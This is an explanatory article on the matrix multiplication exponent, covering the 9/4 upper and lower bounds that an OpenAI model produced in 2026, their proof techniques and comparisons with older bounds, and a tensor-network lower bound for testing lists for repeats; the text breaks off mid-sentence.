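Landsberg and Ottaviani noted that nobody had proved a superlinear lower bound for matrix multiplication or any other explicit tensor, and in 2017 Efremenko and colleagues still counted proving one among the basic open problems. A proof that $\omega > 2$ would also have solved that problem.

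### What researchers believed about ω = 2

Landsberg and Ottaviani recorded the computer science community's conjecture that the border rank grows no faster than $n^{2+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, which amounts to $\omega = 2$. In *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication*, Sun (2026) still calls this the long-standing standard conjecture and claims to prove it. The claim cannot be right, because it includes a border rank of at most 2,048 for $32 \times 32$ matrices, while the theorem of November 2026 requires at least $32^{9/4}$, or about 2,435.

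The evidence for the conjecture was weak. The upper bound fell from 2.81 to 2.376 between 1969 and 1990, and no known result ruled out its reaching 2, but it then fell by only about 0.005 in more than thirty years. The early drop was not reliable evidence that $\omega = 2$, nor was the later slowdown reliable evidence that $\omega > 2$, since the known limits of the Coppersmith–Winograd approach explained it whatever the true exponent was. The failure to prove a lower bound above 2 was also poor evidence that $\omega = 2$, because rank methods cannot prove a bound above $8N$ even for a random tensor, whose rank is far higher. In 2016 Landsberg and Michałek saw no viable way to prove an upper bound below 2.3 on the exponent or a lower bound of $2n^2$ on the border rank.

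Some people doubted the conjecture. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post written the day after the proof appeared, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence in $\omega = 2$ and that he was sceptical whenever it came up. He writes that he saw no strong argument for either $\omega = 2$ or $\omega > 2$. The value surprised him less than the fact that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

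## The upper bound of 9/4 in October 2026

In August 2026 the best upper bound on $\omega$ fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Both figures came from the laser method. OpenAI then released three preprints on the problem. According to Li, the first improved the record only slightly, the second proved $\omega < 2.258$, and the third proved $\omega \le 9/4$ over the complex numbers. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. It describes the 9/4 proof as a 13-page paper that establishes the bound without giving an algorithm.

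The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, whose complexity is low and known exactly, and shows how much matrix multiplication one can extract from it. The steps below follow two later versions that hold over every field.

### Breaking up polynomial products

The school method uses $ab$ products to multiply a polynomial with $a$ coefficients by one with $b$ coefficients. But the answer has only $a+b-1$ coefficients, so its values at $a+b-1$ points determine it. Each value is a single product of two numbers, so $a+b-1$ products are enough. The tensor of this operation, $P_{a,b}$, has border rank $a+b-1$ over every field, even one with too few points for this method.

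The tensor $\langle k,l,m\rangle$ multiplies a $k\times l$ matrix by an $l\times m$ matrix. $P_{1,b}$ multiplies one number by a list of $b$ numbers, so it is the same as $\langle 1,1,b\rangle$. Exchanging its sides gives $\langle b,1,1\rangle$ and $\langle 1,b,1\rangle$, and products of these three types give every matrix multiplication tensor. The aim is therefore to break long polynomial products into very short ones.

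The proof does this by degeneration. A tensor $S$ degenerates to a tensor $T$ if applying linear maps to the three sides of $S$, with coefficients that may involve powers of $\varepsilon$, gives $T$ plus an error that goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. A tensor has border rank at most $r$ exactly when $r$ independent products degenerate to it. The proof uses two degenerations of polynomial products, both with the same fixed polynomial $f$, which has $a$ coefficients.

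The first turns two products of $f$ with polynomials of length $b$ into one product of length $b+1$ and one of length $b-1$. Suppose we want $fG$ and $fp$, where $G$ has $b+1$ coefficients and $p$ has $b-1$. Write $G = g + th$ with $g$ and $h$ of length $b$, and compute

$$A = f\,(\varepsilon g - tp), \qquad B = f\,(\varepsilon h + p).$$

Then $A + tB = \varepsilon fG$, because the terms with $p$ cancel, and $B$ is $fp$ up to an error of order $\varepsilon$.

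The second turns one long product into three short ones. If $u$ and $v$ have length $b$, then placing them far enough apart in one long polynomial keeps $fu$ and $fv$ separate in the answer. A polynomial of length $3b+a-1$ has room for a third polynomial $q$ between them, multiplied by $\varepsilon$. Here is the case $a=2$, $b=1$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(f_0+f_1t)(u+\varepsilon q_0t+\varepsilon q_1t^2+vt^3)\\
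&\quad= f_0u+(f_1u+\varepsilon f_0q_0)\,t+\varepsilon(f_0q_1+f_1q_0)\,t^2+(f_0v+\varepsilon f_1q_1)\,t^3+f_1v\,t^4 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The outer coefficients give $fu$ and $fv$ up to errors of order $\varepsilon$. The middle coefficient, divided by $\varepsilon$, gives $f_0q_1+f_1q_0$ exactly. The long product takes five multiplications, while computing the three results separately would take six. In general, the middle part gives $b$ coefficients of the product of $f$ with a polynomial of length $a+b-1$. The tensor of the middle part is $P_{a,b}$ with the second and third sides exchanged.

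### Separating blocks that share a side

These pieces all contain the same $f$. In tensor language, they are blocks that share their first side. Arnold Schönhage's 1981 theorem, the standard rule for turning a sum of matrix products into a bound on $\omega$, cannot be applied to them directly because it requires independent blocks.

Strassen encountered this problem in 1987 with a tensor made of two blocks, $\langle q,1,1\rangle$ and $\langle 1,q,1\rangle$, that share a side of length $q$. Its border rank is only $q+1$. Li explains that one cannot simply stack the blocks in its powers into a larger matrix, because the same index is a row index in one block and a column index in another. Strassen's laser method discards blocks until the remaining ones are independent. This gives $4q^\omega \le (q+1)^3$, and the best choice, $q=5$, yields $\omega < 2.48$. If stacking were possible, the result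 would be $(2q)^\omega \le (q+1)^3$, and $q=3$ would give $\omega < 2.3212$.

OpenAI's second and third preprints showed that stacking is possible asymptotically. With the new separation step, a tensor known since 1987 is enough to beat every bound the laser method had produced. Li therefore considers this step the most important part of the preprints.

It works by making labelled copies of the shared side. Suppose blocks $T_1,\dots,T_m$ share their first side, and multiply their sum by $P_{m,t}$. Every entry now carries an extra label, $i$ on the first side, $j$ on the second and $k$ on the third, and $k = i+j-1$ in every term. On the second and third sides we can also tell which block $\ell$ an entry belongs to, but on the first side we cannot. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam scale the entries on the three sides by $\varepsilon$ to the powers

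$$i^2, \qquad \ell^2 + 2\ell(j-1), \qquad -2\ell k .$$

These add up to $(i-\ell)^2$, so only the terms with $i=\ell$ remain as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The blocks are then independent, each with its own copy of the shared side and a leftover factor of $\langle 1,1,t\rangle$.

For $r$ blocks that are all isomorphic to one tensor $T$, take $m=t=r$. Since $P_{r,r}$ requires $2r-1$ products, $2r-1$ copies of the shared sum produce $r$ independent copies of $T\otimes\langle 1,1,r\rangle$. The shared sum is therefore worth at least half as much as the stacked tensor $T\otimes\langle 1,1,r\rangle$, and this factor of 2 does not affect the exponent in the limit of large powers. OpenAI's own version used a finite Fourier transform and, as Xie notes, lost a factor of 5, which does not affect the exponent either.

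### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

The remaining task is to find the best way to combine these steps. One could apply them in any order, to polynomials of any length and to any power of the tensors, so a direct search is hopeless. OpenAI's proof avoids this search by using a theory that Strassen published in 1988.

A spectral point is a function $\varphi$ that assigns a non-negative number to every tensor. It equals 1 on a single product, is additive over independent tensors and multiplicative over $\otimes$, and never increases when one tensor restricts or degenerates to another. The ranks of a tensor's three flattenings are examples of spectral points. The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all spectral points. Strassen proved that $S$ is asymptotically at least as powerful as $T$ exactly when $\varphi(T) \le \varphi(S)$ for every spectral point $\varphi$. In particular, $2^\omega$ is the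 largest value that any spectral point takes at $\langle 2,2,2\rangle$.

An upper bound on $\omega$ thus follows from an inequality that holds for all spectral points. Nobody knows whether the spectral points constructed so far are all there are, but the proof uses only the defining properties. These imply that

$$\varphi(\langle 1,1,n\rangle) = n^{p_1}, \quad \varphi(\langle n,1,1\rangle) = n^{p_2}, \quad \varphi(\langle 1,n,1\rangle) = n^{p_3},$$

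with exponents between 0 and 1, and that $\varphi(\langle n,n,n\rangle) = n^{p_1+p_2+p_3}$. For each of the three flattenings, one exponent is 0 and the other two are 1, so the sum is 2. To prove $\omega \le 9/4$, one must show that the sum never exceeds 9/4.

The separation step becomes an inequality about $\varphi$. If $T_1,\dots,T_m$ share their first side and $p_1 > 0$, then

$$\varphi(\text{shared sum})^{1/p_1} \;\ge\; \varphi(T_1)^{1/p_1} + \dots + \varphi(T_m)^{1/p_1}.$$

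For $m$ single products that share a side, the shared sum is $\langle 1,1,m\rangle$ and both sides of the inequality equal $m$. One proves the inequality for blocks of different kinds by taking a large power of the shared sum, grouping the resulting blocks by how often each $T_\ell$ occurs in them, and applying the separation step to each group.

### Where 9/4 comes out of the algebra

Suppose first that $\varphi$ treats the three sides alike, so that all three exponents equal some $p > 0$ and exchanging sides changes no value. Let $h(a,b) = \varphi(P_{a,b})^{1/p}$. Then $h(1,1)=1$ and $h(a,b)=h(b,a)$. By the inequality for shared sums, the two degenerations of polynomial products give

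$$
\begin{aligned}
h(a,b+1)+h(a,b-1) &\le 2h(a,b),\\
3h(a,b) &\le h(a,3b+a-1).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first inequality means that $h$ is concave in $b$: each further coefficient adds at most as much as the one before. By the second, with $b=a$, lengthening one polynomial from $a$ to $4a-1$ coefficients at least triples $h$. These $3a-1$ extra coefficients together add at least $2h(a,a)$. The first of them adds at least the average, so

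$$h(a,a+1) \;\ge\; \Bigl(1+\frac{2}{3a-1}\Bigr)h(a,a).$$

For the same reason, lengthening the other polynomial by one coefficient multiplies $h$ by at least $1+\frac{2}{3a}$. Increasing both lengths from $a$ to $a+1$ therefore multiplies $h$ by at least about $1+\frac{4/3}{a}$, which is approximately the factor by which $a^{4/3}$ grows. Multiplying the exact factors, starting from $h(1,1)=1$, gives $h(a,a) \ge a^{4/3}$.

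On the other hand, $P_{a,a}$ costs only $2a-1$ products, so $\varphi(P_{a,a}) \le 2a-1$. Together,

$$a^{4/3} \;\le\; h(a,a) \;\le\; (2a-1)^{1/p} \qquad\text{for every } a.$$

The right-hand side grows like $a^{1/p}$. If $1/p$ were smaller than $4/3$, the inequality would fail for large $a$. So $p \le 3/4$, and the sum of the three exponents is at most $3 \cdot \frac34 = \frac94$.

A spectral point may also have different exponents for different sides. If so, one multiplies the values of $P_{a,a}$ over all six orders of its sides, and the AM-GM inequality shows that unequal exponents cannot give a larger sum.

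Any fixed $a$ gives a bound on $\omega$, but these bounds approach 9/4 slowly as $a$ grows. The formula in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* gives 2.74 for $a=2$ and 2.65 for $a=3$, and it doesn't beat the record of August 2026 until $a$ reaches 190.

### Explicit algorithms and other fields

OpenAI's argument covered only the complex numbers, and it proved that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Mathematicians closed both gaps within weeks.

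Doğan and colleagues replaced the spectral points with a version of the "value" of a tensor, which Coppersmith and Winograd introduced to measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from the tensor's powers. Their version allows auxiliary matrix products as long as one subtracts their contribution at the end, and it averages over all six orders of the sides. It satisfies the inequalities for $h$ over every field, so the calculation above applies without a separate case for unequal exponents. They also formalized the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Yuval Filmus independently found another proof based on tensor value.

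Doğan and colleagues credit Lü with the improvement to OpenAI's separation step that first made the argument work in any characteristic. Uznański and Song extended the method to rectangular matrices, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* gives rectangular bounds over every field. These bounds imply that multiplying an $n\times n^k$ matrix by an $n^k \times n$ matrix has exponent 2, the lowest possible, for every $k \le 1/2$. The laser method had reached this only for $k$ up to about 0.321. For $k\ge 1/2$ the bound on the exponent is $1+k+\frac{1}{4k}$, which is 9/4 at $k=1$.

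Shpilka (2026) gave the first explicit algorithm on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three days later, Pass (2026) gave another construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. It works with integers throughout and, like Strassen's, ends in an identity that multiplies two $v\times v$ matrices using a fixed number $r$ of products, where $\log_v r$ can be made as close to 9/4 as one likes.

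Pass starts from $c$ products of one polynomial $f$ with polynomials of length $b+1$, where $c$ is at least $a+2b-1$. From these he extracts $c+1$ products of length $b$ and one middle part, so $c$ products become $c+2$, but each of the original $c$ needs one extra coefficient. For $c=a+2b-1$, the same count follows from OpenAI's two degenerations. Moving one coefficient from each of $c-1$ polynomials to the last polynomial gives it $3b+a-1$ coefficients, and it can then be split into three.

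Pass repeats the step in many variables at once, which multiplies the gains, and then uses interpolation to give each product its own left factor. Exchanging the roles of inputs and output extends the saving from one matrix dimension to all three. The construction reaches every exponent above

$$\frac32\cdot\frac{\log\bigl(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\bigr)}{\log\bigl(1+\frac2c\bigr)} .$$

For large $c$ the two logarithms are close to $3/c$ and $2/c$, so the expression tends to $\frac32\cdot\frac32 = \frac94$. For $c=10$ it is about 2.367, already below the August record. The algorithm is unusable in practice, and Pass calls it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous.

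### Why these ingredients stop at 9/4

In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also prove that no other combination of the same steps gives an upper bound below 9/4. Their result covers derivations of any length that use only the border rank of polynomial products, the separation step, the two degenerations, and the standard rules for combining tensors.

The proof consists of a function $F^\star$ that never increases along a permitted step. For a polynomial multiplication tensor with sides of length $x$, $y$ and $z$, in any order, it is

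$$F^\star = \Bigl(\frac{3m-1}{2}\Bigr)^{1/4}\Bigl(\frac{x+y+z-m}{2}\Bigr)^{3/4}, \qquad m=\min(x,y,z).$$

It adds over independent tensors, multiplies over $\otimes$, and satisfies the inequality above with equality for blocks that share a side. These rules give $r$ independent products the value $r$ and $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ the value $n^{9/4}$. If the permitted steps lead from $r$ products to $\langle n,n,n\rangle$, then $n^{9/4} \le r$, and the resulting bound on $\omega$ is at least 9/4.

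The function's formula gives $\frac{3a-1}{2}$ for $P_{a,a}$ and exactly $3^{3/4}$ times as much for $P_{a,4a-1}$. With $p=3/4$, the inequality $3h(a,a)\le h(a,4a-1)$ in the decisive step therefore holds with equality. Getting below 9/4 with these ingredients would require a new degeneration that increases $F^\star$.

The barrier left open whether such a degeneration exists. $F^\star$ is defined on formal expressions built from polynomial multiplication tensors, and the proof that it never increases covers only the steps on the list. An algorithm may use any linear combinations of the entries. If someone in October had multiplied $1000\times1000$ matrices with five million products, fewer than $1000^{9/4}\approx 5.6$ million, that would have proved $\omega<9/4$ without contradicting the barrier, because the algorithm would have had to use a step that is not on the list.

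A lower bound for all algorithms requires a true spectral point, a function that never increases under any degeneration. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam wrote that they did not know whether $F^\star$ agrees with a spectral point on these tensors, and that $\omega$ would equal 9/4 if it did. By Strassen's theorem, the November lower bound implies that some spectral point takes the value $2^{9/4}$ at $\langle 2,2,2\rangle$, but not that this spectral point agrees with $F^\star$ on polynomial multiplication.

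## The theorem of 24 November 2026 and how it compares with older bounds

OpenAI's November paper, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, proves that $\omega = 9/4$ over every field. It also gives a bound for each single size. For every $n \ge 2$, as Maier reports it, a formal arithmetic circuit that multiplies two $n\times n$ matrices has at least

$$\left\lceil \tfrac12\, n^{9/4} \right\rceil$$

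nonscalar gates, where the brackets stand for rounding up. The circuit may divide, and additions and multiplications by constants are free. Bilinear algorithms have less freedom, and the bound for them is twice as high. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, gives it as $n^{9/4}$ products.

The word "formal" means that each output must equal the corresponding entry of the product as an algebraic expression, not just take the same value on every input. The two requirements are equivalent over the complex numbers but not over finite fields. Over the integers modulo 2, for example, $x^2$ and $x$ are different expressions that take the same values at 0 and 1.

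For this reason the theorem gives no bound on operations with bits. A Boolean circuit works on bits with gates such as AND, which multiplies two bits, and exclusive-or, which adds them modulo 2. It resembles an arithmetic circuit modulo 2, but it only has to output the right values, so it may produce $xy^2$ in place of $xy$, which has the same value on bits. The classical conversion of circuits into bilinear algorithms fails here because it keeps only the quadratic part of each expression, and $xy^2$ has none. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that nobody has proved the bound for Boolean circuits. Gasarch writes that "the good money" expects the bound to hold for them too, but expects a proof to take a long time. Gasarch's own answer is "Just wait 35 days", given the pace of that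 autumn.

### From the exponent to a bound at every size

It may seem odd that a statement about the growth rate for huge matrices also gives a bound for $16\times16$ ones, with no unknown constant. But this takes only the two classical inequalities: the rank of $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ is never below $n^\omega$, and a circuit with $L$ nonscalar gates yields a bilinear algorithm with at most $2L$ products. Hence

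$$2L \;\ge\; \text{rank of } \langle n,n,n\rangle \;\ge\; n^{9/4},$$

and since $L$ is a whole number, we can round $n^{9/4}/2$ up. This reproduces both of the paper's bounds exactly, including the factor of two between them.

For example, suppose a circuit could multiply $16\times16$ matrices with 255 nonscalar gates. It would give a bilinear algorithm with 510 products. Applying that algorithm recursively would give $\omega \le \log_{16} 510 \approx 2.2486$, which is below the lower bound of 9/4. So at least 256 gates are necessary.

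*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), a report on an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, points out that OpenAI formalized the exponent but not the bound for individual sizes. The gap is small because everything between the two is textbook material.

The same derivation shows why the bound is weak for small matrices. It depends only on how the number of products grows under unlimited recursion, and for very large matrices much better algorithms than the original one are available. For $n=2$ the bound is $2^{9/4}\approx 4.76$, which means at least five products, while the true minimum is seven.

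### The new bound against the old ones

Before November, the best lower bound that held over every field was $2.5n^2-3n$, both for products in bilinear algorithms and for nonscalar gates. The following table compares it with the new bounds. All values are rounded up.

| $n$ | New bound on products | New bound on gates | Older bound on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| 16 | 512 | 256 | 592 |
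| 81 | 19,683 | 9,842 | 16,160 |
| 625 | 1,953,125 | 976,563 | 974,688 |
| 1,024 | 5,931,642 | 2,965,821 | 2,618,368 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 249,970,000 |

For small matrices the older bounds are stronger. The new gate bound doesn't reach the trivial value $n^2$ until $n=16$, and it doesn't exceed $2.5n^2-3n$ until $n=621$. The ratio of the new bound to the old one then grows like $n^{1/4}$, reaching about 2 at $n=10{,}000$ and 20 at $n=10^8$.

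The bound on products does better because it avoids the factor of two. It overtakes Bläser's $2.5n^2-3n$ at $n=34$ and, over the complex numbers, the sharper earlier bound $\tfrac83n^2-7n$ at $n=38$. At $n=81$ it equals $3n^2$. No earlier general bound exceeds $3n^2$ over any field, so the new bound is the strongest known for every $n>81$.

The $n^{9/4}$ lower bound also holds for border rank, where its gain at moderate sizes is largest. At $n=16$, the previous record, $2n^2-\lceil\log_2 n\rceil-1$, gives 507, and the new bound gives 512. The new bound exceeds $2n^2$ for every $n$ above 16.

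For very small formats, case-by-case work still gives much stronger bounds than the new theorem. For multiplying two $3\times3$ matrices, the theorem gives a lower bound of 12 products. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a proof from October 2026 that at least 21 are needed over every field, and another that exactly 23 are needed over the two-element field.

The theorem also doesn't give the exact number of multiplications needed at any practical size. For $n = 1{,}024$, Faisal compares the new lower bound of 5.9 million multiplications with about a million from the trivial bound and 1.07 billion from the schoolbook method. Strassen's algorithm uses 282 million, which is 48 times the new bound. The smallest possible number lies between 5.9 million and the count for the best known algorithm.

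The theorem has no bearing on computing speed either, because it bounds the number of gates, not the time on a chip. Faisal writes that chips rarely use the methods with low exponents anyway, because those methods have such large overheads.

### Rectangular matrices

Suppose that $R$ products are enough to multiply an $n\times m$ matrix by an $m\times p$ matrix. We can multiply the tensor of this operation by its two rotated versions, as in Bini's construction, and obtain an algorithm for square matrices of size $nmp$ with $R^3$ products. By the theorem, $R^3 \ge (nmp)^{9/4}$, so

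$$R \;\ge\; (nmp)^{3/4}.$$

When $p = n$, this lower bound exceeds $n^2$ if $m > n^{2/3}$. For example, if $n$ is a million, the bound is $10^{12}$, or $n^2$, when $m = 10{,}000$, and about $5.6\times10^{12}$ when $m = 100{,}000$.

This limits the dual exponent, which measures how thin matrices must be for multiplying them to take about as few steps as writing down the answer. It is the largest $k$ for which multiplying an $n\times n^k$ matrix by an $n^k\times n$ matrix has exponent 2. According to Faisal, the paper places it between 1/2 and 2/3. The lower bound comes from the October algorithms, and the upper bound follows from the inequality above. Before the theorem, nobody could rule out a dual exponent of 1, which would follow from $\omega = 2$.

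For $k$ between 2/3 and 1, the inequality implies that the exponent is at least $\tfrac34(2+k)$, while the upper bound from October is $1+k+\tfrac{1}{4k}$. The gap between the two bounds is largest at $k=2/3$, where it is 1/24. At $k=0.8$ the bounds are 2.1 and 2.1125, and at $k=1$ both are 9/4.

The new inequality does not improve the lower bound for very lopsided matrix products. For a $2\times22$ matrix times a $22\times22$ matrix, it gives a lower bound of 174 multiplications, while flattening gives 484 and the best earlier bound is 514.

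### Strassen's conjecture on tight tensors

According to Faisal, the paper also points out that the theorem refutes a prediction Strassen made in 1994 about tight tensors. A tensor is tight if, in suitable coordinates, one can give every entry on each of the three sides a whole number, with no repeats on the same side, so that the three numbers belonging to any nonzero cell add up to zero. Matrix multiplication has this property. Give $x_{ij}$, $y_{jk}$ and $z_{ik}$ the numbers

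$$i - nj, \qquad nj - n^2k, \qquad n^2k - i .$$

They add up to zero for every choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$, and no two entries on the same side share a number.

Doğan and colleagues show in a short lemma that a tensor's flattening ranks never exceed its asymptotic rank. Strassen conjectured that the largest flattening rank of a tight tensor equals its asymptotic rank, so linear algebra would be enough to determine how fast the rank of the tensor's powers grows. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) states a broader version for all three-way tensors over the complex numbers. Both versions imply $\omega = 2$, because the three flattenings of $\langle2,2,2\rangle$ each have rank 4. The asymptotic rank of $\langle2,2,2\rangle$ is $2^{9/4}\approx4.76$, so this tensor is a counterexample to both.

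The broader version gave a reason to expect fast matrix multiplication, but it relied on the false general principle that the rank of large powers of any tensor grows only as fast as the tensor's flattenings require.

### The proof in outline

The proof is by contradiction. It reaches matrix multiplication through element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words (strings of bits) in a list are different. Maier describes the chain of claims as follows.

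1. Suppose that $\omega$ is smaller than 9/4 by some fixed margin.
2. A tensor network can test a list for repeats. This is a graph with a small tensor at each vertex and a summed index on each edge, and together the small tensors compute one larger function. The paper uses trivalent networks, in which every vertex touches at most three edges. One way to build such a test is to sort the list, which puts equal words next to each other, and then to compare neighbours.
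3. These networks have a minimum size. Their cost per input bit is at least a fixed power of the word length, even if one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them.
4. The supposed algorithm for matrix multiplication would make it possible to compress the networks, and to do so over and over.
5. After enough rounds, the networks would be smaller than the proven minimum. So the supposed algorithm can't exist, and $\omega\ge9/4$.

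Computer scientists often show that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another. Such a reduction proves a lower bound for the first problem only if one is already known for the second, and very few were known. The proof therefore needs both a reduction and a lower bound on size to start from. The paper relies on companion papers, which OpenAI released the same day, for that lower bound.

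The condition about many lists makes the third claim harder to prove, but the contradiction depends on it. Fast matrix multiplication helps when combining many small tasks into a large one. If the minimum applied only to networks that test a single list, a network could fall below it on average by handling many lists together, and there would be no contradiction.

The number 9/4 comes from the compression. The paper assigns each tensor a "price", which behaves like a distance between the locations of the tensor's shared indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle. Maier writes that the critical configuration is a tripod with three equal arms and that this gives the ratio 9/4. Most of the paper's 111 pages derive the compression from this picture.

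The new proof cannot be a rank method. Efremenko and colleagues proved that, over large fields, such methods cannot give a lower bound above $8n^2$, and $n^{9/4}$ is larger than that for every $n$ above 4,096. The new proof uses the supposed algorithm to rebuild networks and derives the contradiction from the size of those networks rather than from the rank of a matrix, so the theorem about rank methods does not cover it.

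### How OpenAI produced the paper

The paper lists OpenAI as its only author. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote it, along with most of the other manuscripts in the company's public mathematics repository on GitHub. The repository grew out of an evaluation of the model on open research questions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that OpenAI counted 372 results when the repository launched in October and said that a single AI agent had produced almost every one from a single prompt.

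A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), gives figures for late November. By then, the model had received about 4,000 questions, and the repository held 730 manuscripts in 375 series. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs. The results that OpenAI selected had taken an average of about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses for thinking. That average covers the whole collection, so it doesn't show how long the model worked on matrix multiplication.

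The matrix paper was one of nine that OpenAI added on 24 November. Aaronson describes another from the same evening, which shows that a Fourier transform of length $N$ requires about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ linear gates. Again, the paper proves both the upper and the lower bound.

OpenAI calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data, rather than polished academic papers" and warns that results without a formal proof could have problems. Maier notes that the company withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October after someone found a sign error.

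## The first half of the proof, that testing a list for repeats needs large tensor networks

Section 2 of OpenAI's paper proves that tensor networks that test lists for repeated words must be large. The paper's proof by contradiction relies on this lower bound, whose statement does not involve matrix multiplication.

### Networks of small tables

A trivalent tensor network over a field $F$ is a graph in which every vertex touches at most three edges. Each edge carries one bit. Each vertex holds a tensor, a table with one number from $F$ for every setting of the bits on its edges, so a vertex with three edges has eight numbers. Some edges have a free end, where the input bits enter, and the rest are inner edges.

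To evaluate the network on an input $x$, go through every way $y$ of setting the bits on the inner edges. For each one, look up the entry $T_v(x,y)$ in the table of every vertex $v$ and multiply these entries together. The value of the network is the sum of all these products:

$$f(x) = \sum_y \prod_v T_v(x,y).$$

The size of the network is its number of vertices, not the number of terms in the sum, which is $2^m$ when there are $m$ inner edges.

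A tensor network can test whether the two-bit words $a_1a_2$ and $b_1b_2$ are equal with just two vertices and no inner edges. One vertex joins $a_1$ to $b_1$, and its table has a 1 where the two bits agree and a 0 where they differ. The other does the same for $a_2$ and $b_2$. The product of the two entries is 1 if the words are equal and 0 otherwise.

A test for repeats needs the opposite answer, 1 if the words are different, and this takes three vertices. Let $X(a,b,c)$ be 1 if $c = a+b$ modulo 2 and 0 otherwise, so that $c$ must be 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they agree. Let $O(c_1,c_2)$ be 0 if both bits are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network is then

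$$f = \sum_{c_1,c_2} X(a_1,b_1,c_1)\,X(a_2,b_2,c_2)\,O(c_1,c_2).$$

For the words 10 and 11, the four terms of the sum are as follows.

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $X(1,1,c_1)$ | $X(0,1,c_2)$ | $O(c_1,c_2)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

They add up to 1, as they should. If both words are 10, only the term with $c_1=c_2=0$ has two nonzero $X$ factors, and $O$ is 0 in that term, so the value is 0. For words of $k$ bits, the same design uses $k$ vertices to compare bits and $k-1$ to combine the results, or $2k-1$ in all.

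### Networks and circuits

In a longer list, each word is used in several comparisons. A copying vertex, whose table holds a 1 only when its three bits are all equal, turns one edge into two that carry the same bit.

Copying vertices let us rebuild any Boolean circuit as a network. Each gate becomes a vertex with two input edges and one output edge. The vertex's entry is 1 when the output bit is the gate's output for the two input bits, and 0 otherwise. For a given input to the circuit, only one setting of the inner edges is consistent with every gate, so the long sum has a single nonzero term. Go Check Yourself proved that a circuit with $n$ input bits and $s$ gates becomes a network with at most $n+3s+2$ vertices over the two-element field. The gates account for $s$ of these, and copying takes at most about one vertex for each of the $2s$ gate inputs. A lower bound for networks therefore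 gives one for Boolean circuits, as outside researchers pointed out in December.

Networks can also do things for which no small circuit is known. Suppose a circuit has extra inputs besides $x$, and the edge for each one ends in a vertex whose table is $(1,1)$. The network then sums the circuit's output over all settings of the extra bits. Over the complex numbers, this sum is the number of settings that make the output 1. Over the two-element field, it is 1 if that number is odd and 0 if it is even. A thousand extra bits have $2^{1000}$ settings, but summing over them adds only a thousand vertices to the network. A lower bound on networks has to cover all such computations, including those where enormous numbers of terms cancel, so it is harder to prove than a lower bound on circuits alone.

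### Testing a list by sorting it

The paper considers lists of $2^w$ words, each $2w$ bits long, where $w$ is a whole number. Such a list has $n_w = 2^w\cdot 2w$ bits. The pair of two-bit words above is the case $w=1$. For $w=10$, the list has 1,024 words of 20 bits each, or 20,480 input bits.

With this word length, lists with repeats and lists without them are both common. There are $4^w$ possible words and about $4^w/2$ pairs of positions in the list, so the average number of equal pairs in a random list is about $1/2$. For large $w$, about 61% of all lists have no repeats.

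The obvious test compares every word with every other. A network can do this by joining copies of the $2k-1$ vertices above, one for each pair of words. It needs no extra vertices to combine the answers, because the value of a network is already a product. Each input bit takes part in $2^w-1$ comparisons, and the number of vertices grows roughly as the square of the number of input bits.

Sorting the list first and comparing only neighbours takes much less computation for long lists. Ordinary sorting programs use earlier results to determine the next comparison, which a fixed network can't do. A sorting network instead has comparators at fixed places, arranged so that every list comes out in order. Each comparator takes two words and puts the smaller in the first position and the larger in the second. Maier notes that a sorting network gives a valid test but doesn't calculate its size.

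We can calculate the size from standard constructions. A comparator needs about seven logic gates per bit of word length, four to find the larger word by reading along the bits and three to put the smaller and larger bits in their places. Kenneth Batcher's 1968 sorting network sorts $2^w$ words with $(w^2-w+4)\,2^{w-2}-1$ comparators, which is 24,063 for 1,024 words. We get the right-hand column of this table by adding the gates that compare neighbouring words and applying Go Check Yourself's conversion from circuits.

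| $w$ | Words | Bits per word | Vertices per input bit, comparing all pairs | Vertices per input bit, sorting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 59 | 132 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 2,019 | 500 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 2,084,042 | 2,023 |

If we compare all pairs, the work per input bit doubles each time $w$ increases by 1. With Batcher's network, it grows only like $w^2$. In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found a sorting network with only a constant times $w\,2^w$ comparators, which reduces the growth to $w$. The constant is so large that nobody uses this network in practice, but it doesn't affect the rate of growth.

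### The lower bound

According to Theorem 2.2 of the paper, the cost per input bit has to grow with the word length. There is a constant $\eta > 0$ (eta) such that, for all sufficiently large $w$, every network that tests $t$ lists of this kind together has at least

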